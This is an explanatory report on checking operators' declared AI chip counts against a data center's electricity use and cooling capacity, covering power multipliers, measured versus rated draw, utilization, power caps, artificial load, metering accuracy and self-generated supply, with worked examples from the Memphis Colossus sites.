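# Checking declared AI chip counts against a data center's power use and heat

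## What is being compared, and why

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, in which thousands of specialised processors train and run artificial intelligence models. These processors, called AI chips or accelerators, include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The research institute Epoch AI follows 96 such data centers with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Some of them need less than 50 megawatts (MW), others more than 1,000.

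A declaration is an operator's or a state's statement of how many AI chips, of which types, are in a named data center. Outsiders can rarely go in and count them, but they can often find out how much electricity the site draws or how much heat its cooling equipment can remove. Every working chip uses power and gives off heat, so the declared number implies a range for both. If an operator declares 100,000 chips but the site has never drawn more power than 40,000 would need, then the declaration is wrong, many of the chips are idle, or the power reading is wrong. The site's location is already known, so finding secret data centers is a separate problem.

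### From electricity to heat

AI chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks in large halls. Epoch AI sorts a site's power use into nested levels, starting with the AI chips alone. The server level adds ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. The IT equipment level adds the switches that connect servers and the machines that manage them. The facility level adds cooling, lighting and the losses in power conversion. Much of the equipment in this last level is outdoors, including fans or cooling towers, diesel generators for emergencies, and a substation where the grid connection comes in.

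A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat because it does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. It moves electric charge through transistors and wires, and their resistance turns the electrical energy into heat. The results of the computation leave as electrical or light signals that carry a negligible share of the energy. ACEEE, an American research group on energy efficiency, confirms that nearly all the electricity IT equipment consumes becomes heat. A hall whose computers draw 10 MW must therefore continuously remove about 10 MW of heat, or the machines overheat.

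An outsider can compare three figures: the number of declared chips multiplied by the power each one needs, the reading on the electricity meter, and the heat that the cooling plant appears able to remove. These will not agree exactly, even when the declaration is accurate. For instance, an outdoor chiller's compressors and the site's transformers draw power, but their heat goes directly into the open air, so they add nothing to the load on the cooling plant.

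### The basic quantities

Rated power is the maximum draw that the manufacturer specifies for a chip or server. The Nvidia H100, a common reference chip, has a rated power of 700 watts, the figure that the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses. Because chips run in servers whose other parts also draw power, the more useful figure is the server power per chip, which is the draw of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates from the specifications of Nvidia's own H100 server that this is 1.82 times the chip's rated power.

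IT power is the draw of all the computing equipment on the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it at 1.14 times the power of the AI servers. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Average PUE is based on the energy used over a period, often a year. Peak PUE is based on power capacity and is usually somewhat higher, because cooling draws the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025.

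For a small site with 1,000 H100 chips and a peak PUE of 1.4 the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips | 1,000 × 700 W | 0.70 MW |
| Power of the AI servers | 0.70 MW × 1.82 | 1.27 MW |
| IT power | 1.27 MW × 1.14 | 1.45 MW |
| Facility power | 1.45 MW × 1.4 | 2.03 MW |

The chips account for only about a third of the power the meter could show at full load, so the multipliers matter as much as the chip count. People do not always define these multipliers the same way. In its earlier estimates, Epoch AI used the factor of 1.82 to cover network switches and storage as well, which would put the same site's IT power at 1.27 MW.

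Cooling capacity is the most heat, in megawatts, that the site's cooling equipment can remove. In the example it should be between 1.45 and 2.03 MW, because power supplies and lights heat the halls along with the computers. Like rated power, it is an upper limit. If 300 of the 1,000 chips left the site, facility power at full load would fall to about 1.4 MW, but the cooling units outside would look the same.

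The last quantity measures computing speed rather than power. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that most large training runs now use, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A chip that is twice as fast counts as two. This makes sites easy to compare, but newer chips do more computing per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a site with chips two years newer would match the 1,000 H100s on about 40% of the power, so a declaration that gives only H100-equivalents, without chip types, is hard to check against metered power.

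Even an honest count can be misread by a factor of two. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and its GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. When industry sources report, say, 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", Epoch AI finds that they usually mean 50,000 B200 GPUs. A reader who took them to mean superchips would expect 100,000 GPUs.

### Bought, installed, switched on, used

Power and heat measurements can test a declared count of installed chips, meaning chips that are in the racks, connected and able to run. Purchase records give a different number, and knowing who bought a chip often doesn't reveal which building it is in. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company but had identified the facilities of only 15% of them. Epoch AI has since widened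 its catalogue, and estimates that it covered 46% of deployed computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI also assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and deployment, during which a company can truthfully say that it owns chips that are not yet drawing power.

The main difficulty with this comparison is that power use depends on the chips that are running, while the declaration counts the chips installed. Because of idle time and maintenance, average consumption at the sites Epoch AI follows is typically 60–80% of capacity. A site with 1,000 chips that averages 60% of capacity uses the same energy as one with 750 identical chips that averages 80%. Average consumption alone therefore cannot show whether an operator that declared 1,000 chips has them all but lower demand, or has sold a quarter of them and keeps the rest busy.

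The amount of computing done is less directly tied to power use and heat than the number of chips is. Two operators with the same chips and the same electricity bill may get very different amounts of useful work out of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that training runs commonly reach around 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum, and that the energy an operation takes varies with the workload and the engineers' skill. Rules about what operators may train or run would therefore need closer methods, such as sensors on the chips and an accounting of every chip-hour. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on how much computing power an actor may own can be verified without knowing what the chips do. For that kind of cap, a chip count is the right thing to check.

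### Motives for a false count

An over-declaration states more chips than a site holds. The most practical reason to make one is to hide a diversion. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to Baker and colleagues, so a buyer who may lawfully import the chips can profit by passing them on to someone who may not. The buyer must then account for the missing chips, and the obvious way is to declare them at the site where they were supposed to go. In one smuggling case, replica servers replaced the diverted ones. An export-control officer who suspects a diversion wants to know whether the declared site draws as much power as its licensed chips would need, preferably before asking for a visit.

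Operators may also overstate their chip counts for prestige and money, since a large count attracts customers, lenders and government favour. No public case in the literature on satellite monitoring concerns chip counts directly, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) documents a similar claim about construction progress. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase, but the analyst thinks the release was either optimistic or timed to make construction look further ahead than it was.

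Investors have large sums at stake. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Using the multipliers above, a company that claims 10,000 H100s it doesn't have overstates its IT power by 14.5 MW and its equipment by nearly $380 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says its estimates are intended for investors, researchers, policymakers and the public because the true capacity of these sites had remained opaque.

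An under-declaration states fewer chips than the data center has, or less capable ones. The natural reason to make one is to stay below a limit or avoid a duty to report. Most such limits are still proposals. Scher and Thiergart, for example, suggest that a data center might have to register once it consumes more than 1 MW, which they equate with roughly 1,000 H100s. They argue that a state might cheat on an agreement it had freely signed because the gains from more capable AI go mostly to whoever develops it, while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe. A government that thinks the risk is fairly low may therefore decide that breaking the rules is in its interest. They assume adversaries willing to spend billions of dollars on evading verification.

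Such a state need not hide all its undeclared chips in one place. Developers increasingly know how to spread a training run over distant sites, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 secret data centers of 5,000 each. Keeping 5,000 undeclared chips at each of 20 declared sites would work equally well, and the state wouldn't have to build anything.

Baker and colleagues also note that a country might hesitate to declare its data centers because an adversary could use the list to choose targets. They do not consider this risk decisive, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger.

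### The check in verification proposals

Baker and colleagues offer the most complete plan for verifying an agreement on AI. A Prover, usually a state, declares its chips and how it uses them to a Verifier. The Verifier has to establish that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared work, which involves two separate tasks: accounting for the use of known data centers and finding hidden chips, which may be in a known data center or a secret one. Comparing a declaration with power use and heat directly tests for chips hidden in a known data center. It provides only indirect evidence of a secret site, because chips missing from a declared building must be somewhere else.

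One proposal for verification has six largely independent layers: security features built into the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle cover every part of the problem. The proposal lists satellite and infrared images separately, among 15 supplementary mechanisms judged either too narrow or clearly open to evasion even when done well.

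Baker and colleagues say a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole site's electricity use, but the precise version of their sensor layer could require a custom part between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. An operator could also bring in power through a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, so they suggest checking the metered figure against the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat the site gives off. This report examines that comparison, which they cover in a footnote. They would track chips rather than electricity, because power has many uses, while high-end AI chips have few and take up enough physical space to be traceable.

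Scher and Thiergart list this check as a separate mechanism called power accounting. It compares a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from the type and number of its chips, to gain confidence that no undeclared chips are present. The comparison is harder in a building that mixes older and newer chips, because one megawatt can power very different numbers of them. It is also harder where AI servers share the building with ordinary ones, because part of the load is unrelated to the declaration. Scher and Thiergart would put more weight on inspectors counting chips and cameras monitoring them. They also doubt that power use is a good clue to secret sites, because 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That objection is weaker at a declared site, where the 6 MW must come through a supply that can be metered, but on a 300 MW campus those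 chips would add just 2% to the load.

Other proposals use these tools mainly for searching. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring, and the comparison lists both as ways to detect hidden capacity. But they expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations made when an agreement starts, and someone would then have to check those declarations. The draft treaty does use remote sensing to validate declared facilities independently, without access to the ground, and it treats abnormally high power use as grounds for an inspection. Abnormally low power use would not trigger one, although a site would draw too little power for its declared chips if some of them had been diverted elsewhere.

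The Federation of American Scientists is somewhat more hopeful about images than Baker and colleagues. Its report disputes a 2024 argument by Lennart Heim, a co-author of the RAND paper, and Konstantin Pilz that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The report concedes that ordinary images don't show chips or what happens inside a finished building. It defends using them to confirm visible equipment and estimate capacity broadly, and it recommends that international bodies adopt imagery as one element of verification, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does for nuclear safeguards. Its best example of checking a stated number against a count comes from Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI had an offer of permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center and an aerial survey in the spring of 2025 showed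 35. Turbines can be counted in images because they stand in the open, but the number of chips has to be worked out from the power they draw and the heat they give off.

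## From a declared chip count to an expected power range

Two multiplications turn a declared number of chips into the power that a meter at the edge of the site should show:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Facility power = IT power × PUE

The IT overhead is the ratio of IT power to the power of the AI servers alone. With a peak PUE, the result is the most the whole site should draw. Predicting a year's consumption requires an average PUE and an average IT power, which is much harder to know.

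Epoch AI derives its IT overhead of 1.14 from Nvidia's reference design for a large GB200 installation. It calculates from the GB200 NVL72's specifications that the whole server draws 1.53 times the rated power of its chips. When Epoch AI knows little about the servers, it multiplies rated chip power by the product of these two factors, 1.74, to estimate IT power. For ordinary operators it uses a peak PUE of 1.4, which is roughly the average of a survey figure for data centers above 30 MW (1.44) and an analyst's figure for AI sites (1.35). It uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies because they report lower averages. At a PUE of 1.4, each GB200 chip adds 2.44 times its rated power to the site's peak load.

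The factor of 1.82 in Epoch AI's older documentation for GPU clusters already covers network switches and storage, as 1.74 does. Someone who multiplied it by the 1.14 overhead and applied the result to GB200 chips would overestimate their power use by 19%.

### A worked example

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* covers a data center in Memphis whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX described the first cluster there as approximately 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers, and the rest follows:

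- 210 MW ÷ 110,000 chips = 1.91 kW of server power per chip
- 210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW of IT power
- 239 MW × 1.2 = 287 MW for the facility, or 335 MW with a PUE of 1.4

The first line also helps check what SpaceX's wording means. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026), gives 1,200 watts as the top power setting of each GPU in a GB200. If SpaceX had been counting superchips with two GPUs each, 210 MW would be shared among 220,000 GPUs. That is 0.95 kW per GPU for the whole server, which is less than the GPU alone can draw. The 210 MW also can't be the power of just the GPUs, because 110,000 of them draw at most 132 MW. It could be the power of all the IT equipment, in which case the 239 MW is 14% too high.

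Without SpaceX's megawatt figure, the 1.74 shortcut would have given 230 MW. The peak estimate is therefore fairly stable for a chip and server that Nvidia has documented well.

### Server power by chip type

A chip's name doesn't fix its rated power. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, list the B200 at 1,000 watts in an eight-chip server, while the B200s in a GB200 can take 1,200. The declaration should therefore name the server as well as the chip. The table below divides the published power of five systems by the number of chips in each. The rack figures come from *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026), except that the higher GB200 figure and the one for Huawei's machine come from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*

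| System | AI chips | Power of the system | Server power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX H100 or H200 | 8 | 10.2 kW | 1.28 kW |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120–145 kW | 1.67–2.01 kW |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 kW | 1.88 kW |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 220 kW | 3.06 kW |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 600 kW | 1.56 kW |

The two figures for the GB200 rack differ by a fifth, and SpaceX's 1.91 kW lies between them. The Rubin figure is the least certain, because Nvidia has not published the rack's power and the 220 kW comes from an analyst and a server maker. SpaceX's own figures for the GB300 also vary, from 2.0 kW per chip (220 MW for a second cluster of 110,000) to about 1.8 kW per chip ("over 400" MW for at least 220,000 more).

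The expected power per chip also depends on what counts as part of the server. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* subtracts the power of the rack's internal switches before dividing by the number of chips, which gives 1.45 kW per GB200 chip instead of 1.67 kW, or 13% less.

### Measured draw against rated power

These figures are all ratings or planning values, and the servers that researchers have measured mostly draw much less power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines readings from an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public power logs from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that trained benchmark models on up to 64 such servers. Across nine training runs, no server averaged more than 7.79 kW, or 76% of the 10.2 kW rating. Language-model runs of at least half an hour averaged 66–76% of the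 rating. An image classifier that processed its data in small batches averaged 45% because the chips kept waiting for memory. A stress test that pushed all the processors at once reached 8.4 kW, and the highest reading in any run was 8.76 kW. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates of training energy based on rated power were off by 27–37%.

The shortfall comes mostly from the rest of the server and from the workload, since the chips can reach their rating. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power recorded ten times a second on servers with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. A stress test drove the chips to 696 W, just under their 700 W rating. In real use, a server answering a steady stream of chatbot and coding requests levelled off near 2.8 kW, 80% of the combined rating of its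 processors, at about 25 requests a second. Sixteen servers training an image generator together drew between about 12 and 48 kW, with power swinging across that range.

Vercellino and colleagues then fed these recordings into a simulation of a 10 MW site with a mix of training jobs. The site's power never exceeded 7.3 MW over a simulated year, even though every server was busy at times. A simulated 1 MW site that only served users peaked at 0.8 MW. The simulation assumes that real sites run the same few jobs the team recorded, so the peaks are more illustrations than forecasts.

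The power draw of newer chips also depends on the type of work. Zand and colleagues compared eight-chip B200 and B300 servers, sampling the power of one chip in each server 20 times a second. A large image-recognition model, built like a language model from a few very big matrix multiplications, drew 97% of the B200's rated power and 95% of the B300's. ConvNeXt, an older style of image network with many small operations, drew only 36% of the B300's rated power, even though it ran on all eight chips. A site full of working B300s could therefore plausibly draw anywhere from about a third to nearly all of its rated chip power. Most AI data centers run language models, so the higher values are more relevant.

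The best evidence for the GB200 comes from Meta, where Ardestani and colleagues ran a training benchmark on racks of 36 chips and sampled the power every three seconds. With each chip limited to 1,020 watts, the 70th percentile of the readings closely matched the rack's power budget of about 49 kW, or 1.37 kW per chip. That is 28% less than SpaceX's 1.91 kW, although Meta's racks hold twice as many ordinary processors per AI chip as Nvidia's design. At Meta's rate, the 110,000 chips in the worked example would need 172 MW of IT power instead of 239 MW. Using the highest H100 result, 76% of the rating, would give 182 MW.

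Those two results are close partly by luck, since they concern different chips and servers. Their closeness still suggests that SpaceX's figure is nearer to a rating than to a typical draw. An inspector who uses Meta's 1.37 kW should not subtract another quarter for the gap between rated and measured power, because Meta's figure already reflects real workloads.

However, Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements by Patel and colleagues showing that training in commercial clusters left only about 3% headroom, because thousands of chips peak together. Inference, the running of finished models for users, left about 21%. The full peak estimate should therefore remain the top of the range, even if most sites never reach it.

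### Power caps

Operators often set a chip's power limit below its rated power so that they can run more chips on a limited electricity supply. Meta's engineers projected that lowering the limit of a GB200 GPU from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut its speed by 5% and its power by 17%. In their plan, a 150 MW site could run 74,000 chips at 1,200 watts or 86,000 at 960 watts, and the 86,000 chips would do about 11% more work in total. Meta chose 960 watts and installed about 83,000 chips, then raised the limit to 1,020 watts after measuring the racks.

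Someone who knew only the site's power budget and the chips' rated power would have concluded that the site could hold 74,000 chips, and mistaken an honest declaration of 83,000 for a 12% exaggeration.

Cutting the AI chips' power limit by a fifth reduced Meta's power budget per rack by only 12%, from 56.2 to 49.6 kW, because processors, network cards and switches draw about the same power whatever the limit on the chips. Between those two settings, the budget per chip is about 0.64 kW plus 0.76 times the chip's power limit. A fixed multiplier such as 1.53 leaves out the constant part, and it underestimates the power used by the rest of the server more as the limit falls.

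The cap can also change by the hour. Meta's control software lowers the caps when a switchboard reaches 97% of its capacity and restores them minutes later. A declaration would be easier to check if it gave the power cap in force as well as the number of chips, but the operator could change the cap in software after an inspector left.

### Idle chips and machines out of service

People use "utilization" to mean several different things. Vercellino and colleagues use it for the share of servers that have a job. Their simulated training site drew an average of 59% of its rated power when 80% of the servers were busy, and 24% when 20% were. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses it for how hard a server computes relative to its maximum. Its reference case assumes 80% utilization for training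 and, by 2030, 20% for inference, with idle servers drawing 20% of rated power. If power rises in a straight line from idle to rated, training servers would average 84% of rated power and inference servers 36%.

For the 110,000 chips, that means 201 MW of IT power for training and 86 MW for inference. The training figure looks high, as it exceeds every average that Newkirk and colleagues measured. The inference figure is lower because servers get few requests at quiet times; a busy inference server can draw as much power as one in training. ChinaTalk's estimate of 40% utilization for inference is twice the Berkeley one, and an inspector can't use either to determine how busy a particular site is.

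Idle power sets the lower end of the expected range. Newkirk and colleagues report that an idle eight-chip H100 server draws 1.8 kW, 18% of its rating. The idle four-chip servers in Colorado drew 420 watts, or 12%, counting only their processors. If the servers in the worked example idled at 18% and the switches and storage continued to draw their usual 29 MW, the site's IT equipment would draw about 66 MW with no work to do, more than a quarter of the peak.

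*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a state between idle and busy, called execution-idle, in which a program occupies the chip without using it and the chip doesn't drop to its lowest power. In one job on Nvidia's L40S, a smaller chip, the draw was about 110 watts in this state and 35 watts after the program ended. Lei and colleagues recorded 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days and found that the GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at constant rated power. Most were older or smaller models, and only 24 were H100s and eight were B200s. Academic users also leave chips unused more often than a company that trains models around the clock, so the result is a reasonable guide to a lightly managed site.

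Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) projects that very large sites will consume 50–80% of their power capacity. The range depends on cooling, how heavily the machines are used, and how much of the floor space holds equipment that is switched on.

Spare and broken machines also lower the power a site draws for a given declared count. If 5% of the 110,000 chips were in servers switched off and awaiting repair, full-load IT power would be 12 MW lower. If those servers were idle spares instead, it would be about 10 MW lower. Reported chip counts for the same site can differ by a similar proportion. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, earlier reports for the neighbouring site added up to 230,000 GPUs, while Anthropic, which rents all of it, announced over 220,000.

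The gap is larger when someone treats a building's capacity as its chip count. For Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district.

### Artificial load

During training, thousands of chips compute together, then pause together to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how each chip's power draw can fall from near its rating to near idle in these pauses, which can happen once a second or more often. At a large site, these swings amount to tens or hundreds of megawatts and can damage generators. Uptime Institute (2026) notes that inference doesn't cause similar swings.

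Operators can smooth these power pulses by running pointless calculations during the pauses, programming the chips never to fall below a set power, or putting batteries in the racks. Choukse and colleagues built software that runs such calculations and could hold a chip at up to 100% of its rated power. Meta's version draws nearly 800 watts per GB200 GPU, slows training by less than 3%, and removed the pulses from a cluster that filled a whole site.

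Batteries even out the load but barely change average power, apart from their losses. Filler calculations and power floors raise the average. A chip that computes at 1,000 watts 80% of the time and waits at 150 watts the rest averages 830 watts. If filler work keeps it at 800 watts while it waits, the average becomes 960 watts, so the same chips use 16% more power for the same useful work. Smoothing brings real consumption closer to the peak estimate, which makes an accurate count easier to confirm. It also lets an operator with fewer chips than declared make them look busier, though it cannot push them past their power limit.

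Very short spikes exceed the limit. Drew Baglino, whose company sells equipment to manage power fluctuations, told Fortune (2026) that a 1 GW facility may use 1.5 GW "for a split second". According to Choukse and colleagues, Nvidia's data center chips may exceed their rating for about 50 milliseconds but stay within it over a full second. A comparison with the declared count should therefore use power averaged over at least several minutes, not the highest reading from a fast meter.

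### Overheads outside the servers

Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14 is fairly close to two other figures. ChinaTalk starts from a 400 MW site with a PUE of 1.11 and sets aside 48 MW for ordinary servers and storage, which implies an overhead of 1.15, not counting the network between racks. Meta's plans imply about 1.21, because its main training network uses 11% as much power as the AI racks, and support services such as storage and data processing use another 10%. The ratio could be far higher on a campus that also runs ordinary cloud services, and the declaration would have to give that load separately.

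PUE matters more, and it varies with the operator and the weather. Epoch AI's older method used an average of 1.14 for specialised AI data centers in 2023, compared with 1.43 for US data centers overall. ChinaTalk reports averages of 1.08 for Meta and 1.18 for Microsoft. At each main switchboard, Meta planned for 2.7 MW of IT load and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical equipment, a ratio of 1.11, but Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling exceeded its share for short periods in summer. Comparing a July power reading with a declared chip count therefore requires the PUE for July.

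### Power per H100-equivalent

The ranges so far assume that the declaration gives the chip type. When it gives only total computing capacity, the expected power depends heavily on which chips the operator bought. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of IT power by its estimates of capacity gives these figures for three sites:

| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
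|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | B200, B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | H100, H200, B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.23 kW |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |

A declaration of 100,000 H100-equivalents could thus correspond to 85 MW of IT power or 210 MW. The ratios behind these figures are based on rated power and on Epoch AI's inferences about which chips each site holds, so they describe peak load and are as uncertain as those inferences.

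Colossus 1 shows the effect at a single site. Its 200,000 H100s and H200s, which have the same 8-bit speed, needed 278 MW, or 1.39 kW per chip. After the operator added 30,000 B200s, Epoch AI raised its estimates by 62 MW and 76,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.82 kW per added H100-equivalent. Each B200 draws about 50% more power than an H100 but has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed.

Newer chips do not always deliver more computing per watt. Epoch AI expects a Horinger building due to open in early 2028 to hold Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and add 135 MW for about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 kW each. The general trend towards more computing per watt is therefore a poor substitute for knowing the chip model, particularly in China, where export controls limit what operators can buy.

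### How far each factor moves the result

The last table returns to the 110,000 GB200 chips, with 239 MW of IT power at peak, and changes one factor at a time. Multiplying the rows together would overstate the spread because they overlap. For example, a power cap also lowers the measured draw.

| Factor | Plausible range | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rated server power per chip | 1.67–2.01 kW | IT power of 209–253 MW |
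| Power limit per chip | 960–1,200 W | IT power up to 12% lower, about 211 MW |
| Server draw in sustained language-model training | 66–76% of rated power | IT power of 158–182 MW |
| Average draw, from inference to training | 36–84% of rated power | IT power of 86–201 MW |
| All servers idle | 18% of rated server power, with switches and storage unchanged | IT power of about 66 MW |
| Spare or failed machines | 0–5% of chips, as an illustration | IT power up to 12 MW lower |
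| Artificial load | Up to 800 W per chip during pauses | Up to 88 MW in a pause; no change to the peak |
| IT overhead | 1.14–1.21 | IT power of 239–254 MW |
| Peak PUE | 1.11–1.4 | Facility power of 265–335 MW |
| Chip type, if the declaration gives only 278,000 H100-equivalents | 0.85–2.1 kW per H100-equivalent | IT power of 236–584 MW |

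## Measuring the electricity a site uses

The 110,000 GB200 chips in the worked example should draw at most about 287 MW, measured at the edge of the site. How well a meter reading can test that figure depends on where the meter is. A meter at the grid connection measures all the power the site draws from the grid, including power for equipment unrelated to the chip count. Metering closer to the chips excludes some of that equipment but requires more meters.

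### From the substation to the server

A large data center draws power from the grid at high voltage. A substation lowers the voltage, and feeders carry the power to each building, where switchboards divide it between the computers and the cooling. The computers' share goes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries cover short outages, and then through power distribution units (PDUs), which split it among the racks.

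The utility already has a meter at the grid connection for billing. Standards sort such meters into accuracy classes named after their maximum error in percent. The American standard, ANSI C12.20, has classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the international IEC 62053-22 has the same three under slightly different names. Meters can't take 100,000 volts directly, so a voltage transformer and a current transformer first scale down the input. Each adds an error, commonly up to 0.3% in the United States. If all three errors are at their maximum and in the same direction, a class 0.2 meter's reading is 0.8% off. For a site drawing 287 MW, that is 2.3 MW, about as much as 880 of its 110,000 chips add at full load. The current transformer's error can double when it carries only a tenth of its rated current, as it might at a new site.

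The table lists the metering points in the order power reaches them. The meter counts are for the 110,000-chip example and assume 3 MW switchboards, like Meta's, and 1 MW PDUs.

| Position of the meter | What it includes | Usual accuracy class | What an inspector must still subtract | Meters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The whole site, with cooling and transformer losses | 0.2, plus the instrument transformers | Cooling and losses, storage and network, the rest of each server | One per feed |
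| Building feed or switchboard | One building or hall with its cooling | 0.2–0.5 | The same, for that building only | About 100 |
| UPS or PDU output | All computing equipment | 0.5–1 | Storage and network, the rest of each server | About 240 |
| Rack | The servers and switches in one rack | About 1 | The rest of each server | About 1,530 |
| Single chip | The chip alone | No standard class | Nothing | 110,000 |

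Subtracting the power used by other equipment adds far more error than the meter does. If the grid meter shows 287 MW and the inspector knows only that PUE is between 1.11 and 1.4, IT power could be 205 to 259 MW. A meter at the UPS output removes that uncertainty and leaves a smaller one about how much power storage and networking use. For example, if IT power is 239 MW, the AI servers use 198 to 210 MW. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that anything else inside the measured boundary needs its own estimate, and each estimate adds error.

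PUE depends on where the operator measures IT energy. The international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-2, defines three categories, for measurements at the UPS output, at the PDU output or where power enters the IT equipment. Losses in the cables after the UPS count as IT power in the first category and as overhead in the third, so an operator that declares a PUE should also declare its category.

Chips can be counted from the number of servers that are on, without custom meters on each chip, because every server of a given model holds the same number of chips. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power distribution unit (PDU) that feeds each server. On a rack of four H100 servers rated at 41 kW, a 1% metering error is 0.4 kW, while one idle server draws 1.8 kW. A rack meter can therefore detect an idle server, whose draw would be too small to distinguish from measurement error on a grid meter.

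Operators may well object to such detailed readings, because the pattern of a server's power use reveals something about its work. Baker and colleagues address this by borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read the instruments' logs on site under the owner's supervision.

### What the grid meter leaves out

Electricity that a site generates for itself, called "behind the meter" supply, does not pass through the utility's meter. This supply can be large, as it is at the two Colossus sites, which xAI built and its successor SpaceXAI now owns.

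When Colossus 1 opened in July 2024, the grid could supply only 8 MW, and portable generators made up the difference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*. By May 2025 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was providing 150 MW, 8 MW through an old substation and 142 MW through a new one (MLGW, 2025). xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at that time at 278 MW, nearly twice what the grid connection could deliver. Gas turbines covered part of the gap, and about half of those operating were to stay until a second substation was ready, according to Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

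Public figures for 2026 conflict. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 300 MW of grid power for Colossus 1, partly because satellite images appeared to show that the second substation was complete. It also lists 12 turbines totaling about 198 MW and roughly 120 MW of batteries. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), citing the Memphis Commercial Appeal, reports that the city utility supplies less than 160 MW to both Memphis campuses combined. Both could be right if the substations can carry 300 MW and the site draws 160 MW from the grid. An inspector who mistook 160 MW for the site's entire consumption would conclude that Colossus 1 had about 90,000 chips running at full load, whereas Epoch AI's estimate is 230,000.

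The utility's meter would have been almost useless for measuring Colossus 2's electricity use. The computers are in Memphis, and the turbines are at a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) identified the medium-voltage lines that connect the two. Cleanview found no utility power at the site in May 2026, a month before Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power reached 946 MW.

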